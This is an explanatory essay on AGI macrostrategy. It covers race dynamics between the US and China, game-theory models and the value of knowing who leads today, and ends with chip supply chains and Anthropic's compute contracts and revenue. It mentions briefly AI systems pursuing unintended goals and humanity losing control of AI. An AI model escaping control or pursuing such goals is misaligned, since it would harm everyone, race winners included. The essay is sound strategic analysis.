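# Today's AI competition and long-run AGI strategy

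## What is AGI macrostrategy, and whose power does it have to reckon with?

AGI macrostrategy is the study of which large choices, open now to governments, companies and funders, make a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI) more likely. AGI is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary, and a looser one can be met sooner. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI fairly loosely, as AI systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Many writers worry more about superintelligence, which might come after AGI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations scholar Adam Segal describes superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields.

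### Where the word comes from

"Macrostrategy" is the term of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. On his website, Bostrom writes that most of his research aims to understand what he calls our "macrostrategic situation", meaning the larger context in which human civilisation exists, and in particular how present choices bear on long-term outcomes or ultimate values. He thinks people are profoundly ignorant of this situation, and compares them to ants that carry needles with little notion of why. He worries that a person can work hard to change the world and make it worse because they missed a single argument.

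Bostrom calls such an argument a "crucial consideration". The slides for his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* define it as a consideration that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, not one that would require only a minor course correction. Suppose a donor funds research at the most careful AI company she can find, then learns that the company's progress makes all its rivals hurry. That might be a crucial consideration, since it could mean her gift does harm.

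In *How do we invest in the future of humanity?*, the broadcaster Paul Solman (2017) asked Bostrom what someone who cares about people 100,000 years from now should fund. Bostrom admitted that it is hard to forecast the economy even two years ahead, but he offered two ways to narrow the question. The first is to look at existential risks, events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The second is to ask how much one more person or one more million dollars would change. Nuclear war is an enormous danger, but big states with large stockpiles and strong incentives already decide most of what happens, and a newcomer to the disarmament movement would shift the odds only a little. The same effort might achieve more against a neglected danger.

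### The version for AI

AI macrostrategy narrows Bostrom's question to where an extra dollar, year of a researcher's time or political favour would do the most for a good outcome from AGI. Answering it requires combining guesses about when AGI will arrive, how quickly it will improve after that, who will build it and how seriously the builders will take its dangers.

The field is small and loosely defined. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers everything from how an "intelligence explosion" might unfold to what a good future would look like. 80,000 Hours says researchers have no agreed name for this work, and guesses that only dozens of people do the AI-relevant kind full time. It also acknowledges that history offers few precedents and that most of the systems in question don't exist yet, so researchers often can't test their conclusions.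 One could reasonably wait for better evidence, or for better AI tools to do the reasoning, but 80,000 Hours argues that because nobody knows which dangers will turn out to be urgent, a few people should look ahead while the rest deal with what is already visible.

Three choices show the scale of AGI macrostrategy. The first is whether a government should speed up its own AI developers or slow them down. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes this choice for the United States and China. Either country could push towards AGI as fast as possible for fear that the other will gain a decisive edge, or both could conclude that the dangers of haste outweigh the benefits of being first.

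A leading company faces a different choice: whether to publish its research or keep it secret. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, suggests that if a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, then leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. Someone who rejects either condition has much less reason to favour secrecy.

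Finally, funders have to decide which future to prepare for. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, tentatively favours preparing for futures in which powerful AI comes soon, because today's planners have more influence over those. If it comes late, more people will have had time to work on the problem, and today's planners will have had time to change their minds. His argument holds even if AGI is unlikely to come soon, as long as the extra influence makes up for the lower odds.

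### Compute, leads and races

*Compute* is the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation these deliver. A *lead* is the number of months a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. If one company's model can first do a job in January and a rival's in July, the lead in January was six months. A lead in months doesn't measure how far the first company has advanced by July, which may be a long way or hardly at all.

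*Race dynamics* are the changes in each competitor's speed and care that come from knowing others may get there first. For example, suppose two local newspapers have the same scandal. Each editor would like to make one more phone call before printing, to avoid publishing a mistake. But whoever prints second has no story, so both are tempted to skip the call. An editor who knows that the other paper is a week behind has time to make the call.

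Dafoe says the defining feature of a technology race is that being ahead brings large gains. He lists safety, transparency, accountability and democracy among the things competitors then have a reason to give up for speed. Stein-Perlman suggests that the idea that powerful actors have an incentive to race for highly capable AI may itself be harmful, and that strategists might look for ways to stop it from spreading.

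*Cutting corners* means doing less testing, security or safety work than the same actor would do without a rival. A company that tests its models poorly because its managers think the danger is small may be reckless, but it isn't cutting corners in this sense. A company with a large safety team may still be cutting corners if competition has led it to do less than it otherwise would. It is hard to prove that a company is cutting corners, because nobody can observe how the same company would act without competitors.

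### Who can grant and withhold what

Stein-Perlman recommends that a strategist start by working out which actors might matter, what each could do, what it would be good for them to do, what their incentives are and how to get them to act better. For AGI, the list begins with the *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. A developer can release a model or hold it back, publish its methods or keep them secret, and admit outside auditors. It could also merge with a competitor, or promise to stop its own work and help one. Segal adds that these firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The firms also understand their systems better than regulators do, so governments depend on what the firms choose to tell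 them.

Cloud companies own the data centres and rent out computing, so they can offer a developer capacity or make it wait while a competitor trains. Some also build frontier models themselves. *Sovereignty by Download*, from CIGI, a Canadian think tank on international governance, groups Google and Microsoft with OpenAI and Anthropic among a handful of American firms that build models centrally and rent out access to them. CIGI also cites projections that the five largest American cloud operators will spend $600–700 billion on capital investment in 2026.

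Chip makers design and manufacture the processors for those data centres. When demand exceeds supply, they decide which customers get them first, within the limits that governments set.

A developer that spends more than it earns can't go on for long without investors. Private investment in American AI was roughly $109 billion in 2024 and about $286 billion in 2025, according to CIGI. The Chinese figure for 2024 was $9 billion. Investors can make their money conditional on growth or caution, or decline to put in more.

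The United States government spends far less on AI research than the country's companies do. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research money in the 2025 fiscal year with $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, but these differences matter little given the size of the gap. The government's power lies more in law, purchasing and geography. It can regulate developers, nationalise them, block chip exports or take its contracts elsewhere. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do together, and China had 15 percent. It is less clear how far the government can direct the firms. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon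 designated the company a supply chain risk while the American military was still using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal takes the episode as evidence that there is no stable balance between AI firms and the state.

China's government has similar powers and, in Segal's account, uses them more consistently. Chinese technology firms and the state do not always share the same interests, but the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. China can also shut foreign companies out of its market, as it did with Google and Facebook.

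Observers disagree about how much power countries other than the United States and China have. Segal's "middle AI powers" include the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. They can offer or refuse energy, building sites, talent, components and customers, and each hopes that an advantage in one of these will reduce its dependence on Washington and Beijing. Segal suspects that independence may be unattainable, especially if AI starts to speed up AI research and the two leaders' advantage grows. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, agrees that the United States and China are firmly in front and that people usually grant other countries little agency, but it thinks the field may become multipolar if current trends continue.

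Some organisations fit more than one of these categories. Google trains frontier models, rents out data centres and designs its own AI chips, so a decision about one business can also affect a competitor in another. Governments can also be internally divided. Dafoe recalls that when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence already knew of Soviet progress. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not a significant development, but within months public alarm had redirected American technology policy.

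### From ants to superpowers

Race dynamics entered this literature early, in 2013, when Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a game-theory model in which teams skimp on safety precautions to build AI first. Macrostrategy was still a much wider subject. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* studied existential risk, population ethics and the effects of future technology, with AGI as one concern among several. In *Macrostrategy*, a 2016 talk, Bostrom discussed the problems of trying to maximise the expected long-term value of present actions.

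Dafoe made politics central. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", which would examine humanity's highest interests alongside the international dynamics that advanced AI would probably set off. The overview of actors above is an attempt to answer the questions in the summary of another Dafoe talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*: who the relevant actors are, what their interests are and what they can do.

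Dafoe's 2018 research agenda turned these questions into a programme with three parts. The first covers what is technically possible, the second how firms, governments and publics will compete and cooperate, and the third what institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He motivates the agenda with a scenario in which a leading AI lab concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He asks what the lab should do and what advice to give its government. He thought researchers would need to establish, among other things, the current distribution of capabilities, talent and investment.

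By the early 2020s, forecasters had produced detailed estimates of single quantities, especially of when AGI might arrive. Some people in AI safety began to ask for models that would combine these estimates, because the quantities interact. A research programme that needs fifteen years is a poor choice if AGI is five years away. A plan to influence "the first developer of AGI" assumes that one developer will be clearly first, and it is much less useful if several companies reach AGI within weeks of each other. Stein-Perlman also described "nearcasting", the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky's method for making such questions manageable by assuming that transformative AI appears in a world otherwise much like today's.

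In 2025 and 2026, several papers applied formal and informal models to states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the choice between racing to superintelligence and cooperating to reduce its risks as the central question of the subject, and argues that such a race defeats itself. It also argues that a country can pursue general technological advantage without joining the race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon use this game to examine the American and Chinese decision to speed up or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

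Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from that game. In his first model, both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the stable outcome is that each sabotages the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also assumes that countries act in their own interest, but finds that this could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Game theory allows both conclusions because the outcome depends on what each side expects to gain by winning and to lose by waiting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes among its three dangers that humanity loses control of AI altogether, which would harm the race's winners as well as its losers.

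The modellers need a basis for those expectations. A state that believes it is two years ahead has different options from one that believes it is two months behind, and RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) warns that governments may already be setting policy on unstated assumptions about whether early leads last. This supports the claim that a long-run strategy for AGI requires knowledge of present power: who leads and by how much, who controls the compute, who earns the money, and how rivalry is already affecting the care developers take.

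## Why would a long-run strategy need facts about the present?

Someone planning for AGI might doubt that it matters which company leads in 2026 or who owns the chips. AGI may be years away and unlike anything before it, so perhaps a strategy should rest on general principles instead. The argument for studying the present has four premises:

1. The best strategy depends on the conditions when AGI arrives.
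2. Those conditions partly follow from today's.
3. Planners can find out what today's conditions are.
4. Some choices cannot wait until AGI is close.

If all four are true, planners who know the facts about the present will on average choose better than planners who don't. The argument needs all four. If one strategy were best in every case, for instance, planners wouldn't need to know which case they were in, and if every choice could wait, they could learn the facts when they had to choose.

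### Different futures call for different policies

National security is the clearest example of how strategy depends on conditions. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides the people who work on AI and American security into three camps. Sprinters think AGI, which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, is imminent, and that the country that gets it first will probably stay ahead for good. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another, but they don't expect AGI by 2030 and think it may never come. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and say AI today reminds them of the dot-com bubble.

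If the sprinters are right, the United States should build huge data centres for training as fast as it can power them, hoard advanced chips and try to stunt China's progress. It might have to give up a new fighter jet or attack submarine to pay for this. If the marathoners are right, using AI matters more than training it, so the country should build smaller data centres near their users, control costs and recruit talent from India. If the skeptics are right, the country should spend the money on ships and long-range weapons.

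A sprint towards an AGI that never comes could waste hundreds of billions of dollars while China cements its industrial dominance. If the skeptics set policy and are wrong, the country must either accept Chinese dominance or spend more on catching up than either of the other camps would have spent originally. Webster recommends the marathon for now, mainly because the government can later scale it up or down. In August 2025, he also judged that AGI was unlikely in the near term and told policymakers to adjust as new evidence came in.

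In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds based on three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or plateau, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If the first two conditions hold but China isn't racing, that mobilisation is probably unnecessary, and the United States could more comfortably slow down while safety work catches up. If copying is easy and China is racing, the priority is to prepare cyber, biological and military defences against AI that everyone will soon have.

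Plans to prevent misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) also depend on facts about the present. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) offers one plan for a world with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, another for a world where the American government secures one to three years, and a third for a world where the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months.

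These writers chose their cases to bring out differences, so they may exaggerate how much policy should vary. Webster's camps also disagree mostly about how fast the technology will improve, and knowing who leads today wouldn't settle that. Knowledge of today's competition helps more with two of Sullivan and Feldman's questions, those about copying and China.

### What carries the present forward

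Today's conditions affect later ones most obviously through accumulated assets. A data centre that opens this year will probably still be running in three years, and a company that earns more from its current products can buy more chips for the next ones. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) discusses the possibility of an "AGI profit-R&D synergy", in which technologies on the way to AGI are profitable enough to pay for further research towards it.

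Precedents set for today's AI can also last. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum argues that if AI researchers come to see benefiting society as part of their job, they may keep that habit when more powerful systems arrive. Officials and legal scholars who work on today's AI learn things they will need later, and a law written in general terms can outlast the technology that prompted it. Baum's evidence that norms endure is an analogy with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and he concedes that all three evils persist. The analogy may also be too hopeful, because a company might gain billions within a year by dropping a safety norm, and it isn't clear that a new professional norm would survive that temptation.

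Alliances are harder to judge. Sullivan and Feldman count allies among the few things that help the United States in most of the scenarios they consider, partly because export controls are easier to evade if allies don't cooperate. But *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, 2026) describes how quickly such relationships can change. After the Cold War, many people assumed that economic integration would bring states closer and reduce rivalry. That assumption has collapsed, and governments increasingly treat dependence on one another as a weakness. A planner in 2000 who expected countries to have the same friends in 2026 would have made serious mistakes.

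Finally, rivals can learn to trust each other, or at least to know what to expect. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels argues that the Cold War passed without a nuclear exchange because the Soviet Union and the United States became certain of each other's intentions and forces. Their leaders were in constant, direct contact, and arms control negotiations made each side's capacities more visible to the other. That certainty took decades to develop, so governments that start talking when AGI is six months away will not have it.

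Present conditions do affect the long run, though unevenly. Planners can also make a forecast wrong by acting on it. Sullivan and Feldman point out that American export controls affect how hard it is for China to catch up, and that Beijing's view of that difficulty affects whether China races. A forecast that China will stay behind might persuade Washington to relax its controls, and China might then catch up.

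### The dispute over near-term and long-term AI

Researchers had been arguing for years about whether present AI deserves attention from people who care about the distant future. Baum calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Futurists go back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that machines might improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrower systems, and some avoided the larger subject for fear of losing respectability. The argument intensified after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and new AI techniques were beginning to work well. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an existential threat from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote that such worry distracted people from the discrimination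 that existing algorithms were causing.

Baum thinks this is the wrong dispute. Many people on both sides want AI to benefit society, and he would rather they unite against the view that researchers should build AI for its intellectual interest alone. Some technical safety research would help with both current and future systems, as would more AI expertise in government. *Bridging the gap* proposes what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about human extinction might both want outside auditors to inspect AI companies.

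Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise consider it a mistake to see the two concerns as disconnected. They argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They also think people who work on immediate problems could benefit from the forecasting done by those who focus on the long term.

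In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) find that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. They think this confusion makes people argue past each other. For example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey of experts who did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagree about how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem today.

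Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinction between AI and its effects also reveals a neglected subject, the long-term effects of AI that already exists. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gives an example in which biased algorithms, job losses and the growing power of technology companies lock in much more extreme global inequality. Today's competition belongs in the same category, because chip ownership in 2026 is a fact about current AI whose effects could last until AGI.

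These papers make it plausible that near-term and long-term questions are connected, but they are conceptual and don't measure how strong the connection is.

### What planners can learn, and what can wait

Planners can learn what countries and companies are building and spending much more easily than what they intend. A large data centre is hard to hide, and publicly traded companies have to report what they spend. Webster sees little public evidence that the Chinese state takes an AGI breakthrough seriously as a medium-term threat. China is building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's are reportedly unused. But he accepts that China could be pursuing AGI in secret, and that some sprinters may have information the public lacks. He also warns that people tend to notice advances in AI late.

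Some choices cannot wait. Webster doesn't expect the United States to deploy advanced nuclear reactors in large numbers until the 2030s, so anyone who wants electricity from them for AI has to start well before then. Governments also struggle to hire AI experts, Baum observes, because private companies pay much more.

However, planners can postpone some decisions. Stein-Perlman suggests writing a "playbook", which gives a plan for each state the world might be in. A government with a good playbook can wait to see which state it is in before choosing a plan. It still has to decide early what to build and whom to train, or the right plan may need people it doesn't have. A long-run strategy therefore needs present facts mainly for choices that are slow to carry out or hard to reverse.

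### Nearcasting

Karnofsky's *nearcasting* depends on facts about the present because it assumes that transformative AI (AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology) arrives in a world much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", in which election forecasters estimate who would win if people voted today.

In Karnofsky's own nearcast, an imaginary company has good reason to think it can build such an AI within about a year. It trains its models by rewarding answers that people approve of. It can also delay deployment by 6 to 24 months to make the system safer, without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe one in the meantime. With 24 months, the company could test its system, find a problem and train a new one. With no lead, it would have to choose between deploying a system it doesn't trust and watching a rival do so. The planner therefore needs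 a realistic estimate of the lead, even though the company is imaginary.

Karnofsky plans this way partly because a world like today's is easier to picture in detail and gives planners a baseline for asking how the real future will differ. Like Stein-Perlman, he thinks it especially useful to prepare for powerful AI that comes soon, when the world will have changed little. Planners can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions change. He admits that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. His scenario also jumps from a familiar world to a transformed one faster than he expects.

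Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* helps show where nearcasting works. Nearcasting is well suited to a "silent" intelligence explosion, in which AGI arrives before the main decision-making institutions have changed drastically. On another path, AI first greatly speeds up the economy and becomes a much bigger political issue before anyone can build AGI. A nearcast would then be wrong about public opinion and probably about the laws. Planners who think this second path is likely should give nearcasts less weight.

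### What a fact is worth: an invented example

We can work out the value of knowing today's lead in a simple case. Suppose strategy A is for the leading company to use its lead for safety work, and strategy B is to seek an agreement with rivals now. A needs time, while B works slightly better when rivals are nearly level and neither expects to win. The lead when AGI arrives is equally likely to be long or short. The numbers in this example are invented, and each is the chance of a good outcome.

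| Strategy | Long lead | Short lead | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

A planner who doesn't know whether the lead will be long or short gets an average of 0.55 from either strategy. One who knows for certain picks A if it will be long and B if it will be short, for an average of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70, so perfect knowledge adds 0.15.

Real planners can only observe today's lead. Suppose today's lead is equally likely to be long or short and matches the later one with probability 0.75. If today's lead is long, A gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. If it is short, B gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575. The average is 0.625, so the gain halves to 0.075. If the probability of a match is only 0.5, today's lead doesn't help predict the later one and the gain is zero.

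Errors in measuring today's lead reduce the gain further. If planners measure it correctly with probability 0.8, and their errors are unrelated to how the lead later changes, the gain drops from 0.075 to 0.045.

The example also favors the argument, because the planner starts out exactly undecided, when information is worth most. A planner already 90 percent sure of a long lead would choose A and get 0.75, and even perfect knowledge would raise that only to 0.78.

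### What if AGI breaks every trend?

The argument needs today's conditions to be informative about the world up to the moment AGI arrives, when developers and governments make their last choices without it. A critic could object that AGI will change the world so much that today's facts become irrelevant, but that may be true only of the world after AGI. Today's facts can also be informative when a trend doesn't continue. If long leads reliably made companies complacent, for example, a long lead today would predict a short one later. The objection is strongest on Forethought's turbocharged path, because the upheaval there begins before AGI.

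Facts about AI also go out of date quickly. Webster reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A plan based on the 2022 price would have been badly wrong two years later. In the invented example, suppose a planner measures today's lead perfectly, but each quarter there is a 10 percent chance that a long lead becomes short or a short one becomes long. The measurement is worth about 0.06 if AGI arrives after one year and 0.01 if it arrives after three. Planners can measure again, but this only helps with choices they can still revise, so for permanent choices they should look for facts that change slowly.

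### Are some strategies good whatever the facts?

Perhaps planners should look for strategies that work in nearly any world. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, and warns that the plan fails if any one of them is false. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be about 43 percent. A plan that can succeed in several ways is better.

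Several proposals appear to need few facts about the present. Webster recommends that the United States attract skilled workers and fund its leading universities whichever camp is right. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) derives policy goals from the distinctive features of a world with superintelligence. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, lists 39 projects he would like to see. He believes AI safety has moved from theorising to concrete work with clear goals. Someone with the right skills could probably start on one of these projects without first estimating any competitor's lead.

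This is a strong objection. Suppose the invented example had a strategy C that yielded 0.65 under either lead. The planner would choose C by default, and learning today's lead, which has a 0.75 chance of predicting the later one, would add only 0.0125 to the expected value. If C yielded 0.70, the same information would be worth nothing because it would never change the decision.

But judging whether a strategy is robust takes some knowledge of the world. For example, Sullivan and Feldman think export controls on chips would become essentially useless if China built a good alternative to American computing technology, even though the controls might seem helpful in any future where the United States competes with China. Planners also have to divide their money among robust strategies, and the right division may depend on the facts. Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising the essay, describes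 a compromise in which policymakers plan for the case they consider most likely, then test their policies against more dangerous ones.

### Are planners clueless?

The most radical objection is that planners may have missed some of Bostrom's crucial considerations, and so can't tell whether their actions do more good than harm. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*. It is worse than ordinary uncertainty. The planner in the example doesn't know the lead but does know how well each strategy works under each lead, while a clueless planner knows neither.

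Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some overlooked consideration swaps the payoffs of A and B. Both would then average 0.65 under a long lead and 0.45 under a short one, so learning the lead would tell the planner whether to be optimistic but not which option to choose. If the chance of a swap were only 20 percent, perfect knowledge of the lead would still be worth 0.09. But a clueless planner has no good reason to choose either probability, or any other.

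Some people respond that humanity should stop developing AI and look for the missing considerations first. They argue that stopping changes the world least, so its effects are the easiest to predict. This may be right, but stopping would be a large change for an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and whether it would work depends on what rivals do. A planner who favours stopping still needs to know who could defect and how soon anyone would notice.

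Cluelessness is as much a problem for strategies that ignore the present as for those that don't. It is a good reason to be less confident in any AGI strategy, including a robust one, but not a reason to ignore facts about the present.

### Necessary or only useful?

Planners can sometimes choose well without knowing the present, by finding a robust strategy, keeping their options open or getting lucky. They need facts about the present only when they have to commit now, a plausible discovery would change their decision, and no robust alternative does nearly as well. For example, a company that plans to use its lead for safety work can't judge that plan without knowing whether it has a lead, but a foundation that wants to train more AI policy experts may need to know very little about who is ahead.

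For most other decisions, facts about the present are useful rather than necessary, and some are much more useful than others. The most useful are those that will still be true in a few years and could change what planners do. Who controls chips and data centres is probably one of these facts, but which company has the best model this month usually isn't.

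## Who controls the chips, the data centres and the customers?

An AI chip passes through several companies before a developer can train a model on it. A few of those companies have no substitute, and each is subject to a government that could stop its work.

### From lithography machines to power lines

Chip-making starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced kind. The American and Dutch governments have kept these machines out of China since 2019, according to a 2026 explainer on China's AI industry by 80,000 Hours. Washington has a say in ASML's sales partly because the machines contain American parts.

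TSMC in Taiwan uses the machines to make the leading AI processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so companies that compete in chip design depend on the same factories. Taiwan's government can refuse export licences, and the United States can threaten to cut off tools and software that TSMC needs. China could halt production by blockading or attacking the island.

The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips that sit beside them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The United States banned its sale to China in December 2024, and China can't yet make enough. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. It relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

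Nvidia sells more AI processors than any other designer. Its rivals include AMD and two of its large customers, Google (which designs TPUs) and Amazon (which designs Trainium). All four companies are American, so the US government can restrict what they export.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft put many of these chips in their own data centres, and the three companies account for much of the $600–700 billion in capital spending that CIGI cites for 2026. The large cloud companies paid for the first phase of construction from their own cash flow, but The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) describes a recent turn to borrowing and selling shares. Lenders now have some influence over how fast the industry builds.

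Control over electricity is more local. Utilities and grid operators decide when a data centre gets its connection, and regulators decide who pays for the new lines. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

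It is harder to say how much compute each country has. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a ratio of only five. The gap may have grown since then, or the two estimates may count different things. Chinese companies rent many American chips in Southeast Asia, so China has less compute on its own soil than its companies use. The American advantage is large on either estimate, and larger still in chip production, at about 50 to 1. That is presumably because chips made by TSMC in Taiwan for American designers are counted as American.

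### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic depends heavily on other companies for compute. In October 2026 it had to describe the contracts publicly because it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and American law requires a prospectus covering the company's finances and risks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main deals.

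| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | about $161.2 billion | No, except on default |
| Google | Google TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers, from 2028 | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
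| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | Only on breach or non-delivery |
| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda misses deadlines |
| AMD | AMD | over $20 billion (expected) | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

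The deals add up to about $782–807 billion. Just over half of that is for TPUs and a little under a third is for Nvidia chips, so at least one very large customer has alternatives to Nvidia. The total combines minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, and it went out of date within a week. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 put the company's commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About half, $447.5 billion, falls before the end of 2030.

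SpaceXAI is a strange supplier for Anthropic because it also develops Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted compute is delivered. From early 2027 either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI will be able to take away a large part of Anthropic's compute.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute and also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its strategy from its orders. But they have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they would lose something if it failed. Anthropic is now arranging dedicated data centres through other partners so that it depends less on all three.

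### Who earns the money

The firmest revenue figure is probably Anthropic's for 2025, because securities rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives it as $4.59 billion. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are unaudited, but the company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus.

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, and much of what the public knows about its finances comes from unnamed people. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one person familiar with the matter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises press accounts of the same investor presentation that The Information covered. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a later figure, annualized to show what the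 company would earn in a year if sales continued at their latest pace.

| Figure | Amount | Standing |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company, unaudited |
| Anthropic operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | Company, unaudited |
| OpenAI revenue, same quarter | about $10 billion | Press, unnamed source |
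| OpenAI operating loss, same quarter | about $10.9 billion | Press, unnamed source |
| OpenAI annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor measure of the business because most of the loss comes from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with the company's value.

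The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of what it sells through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). This could explain why Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, had a much higher figure in September. Anthropic is still ahead after a rough correction. Partner fees and marketing together cost it about 19 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, and taking the same share off its third-quarter revenue leaves almost $14 billion.

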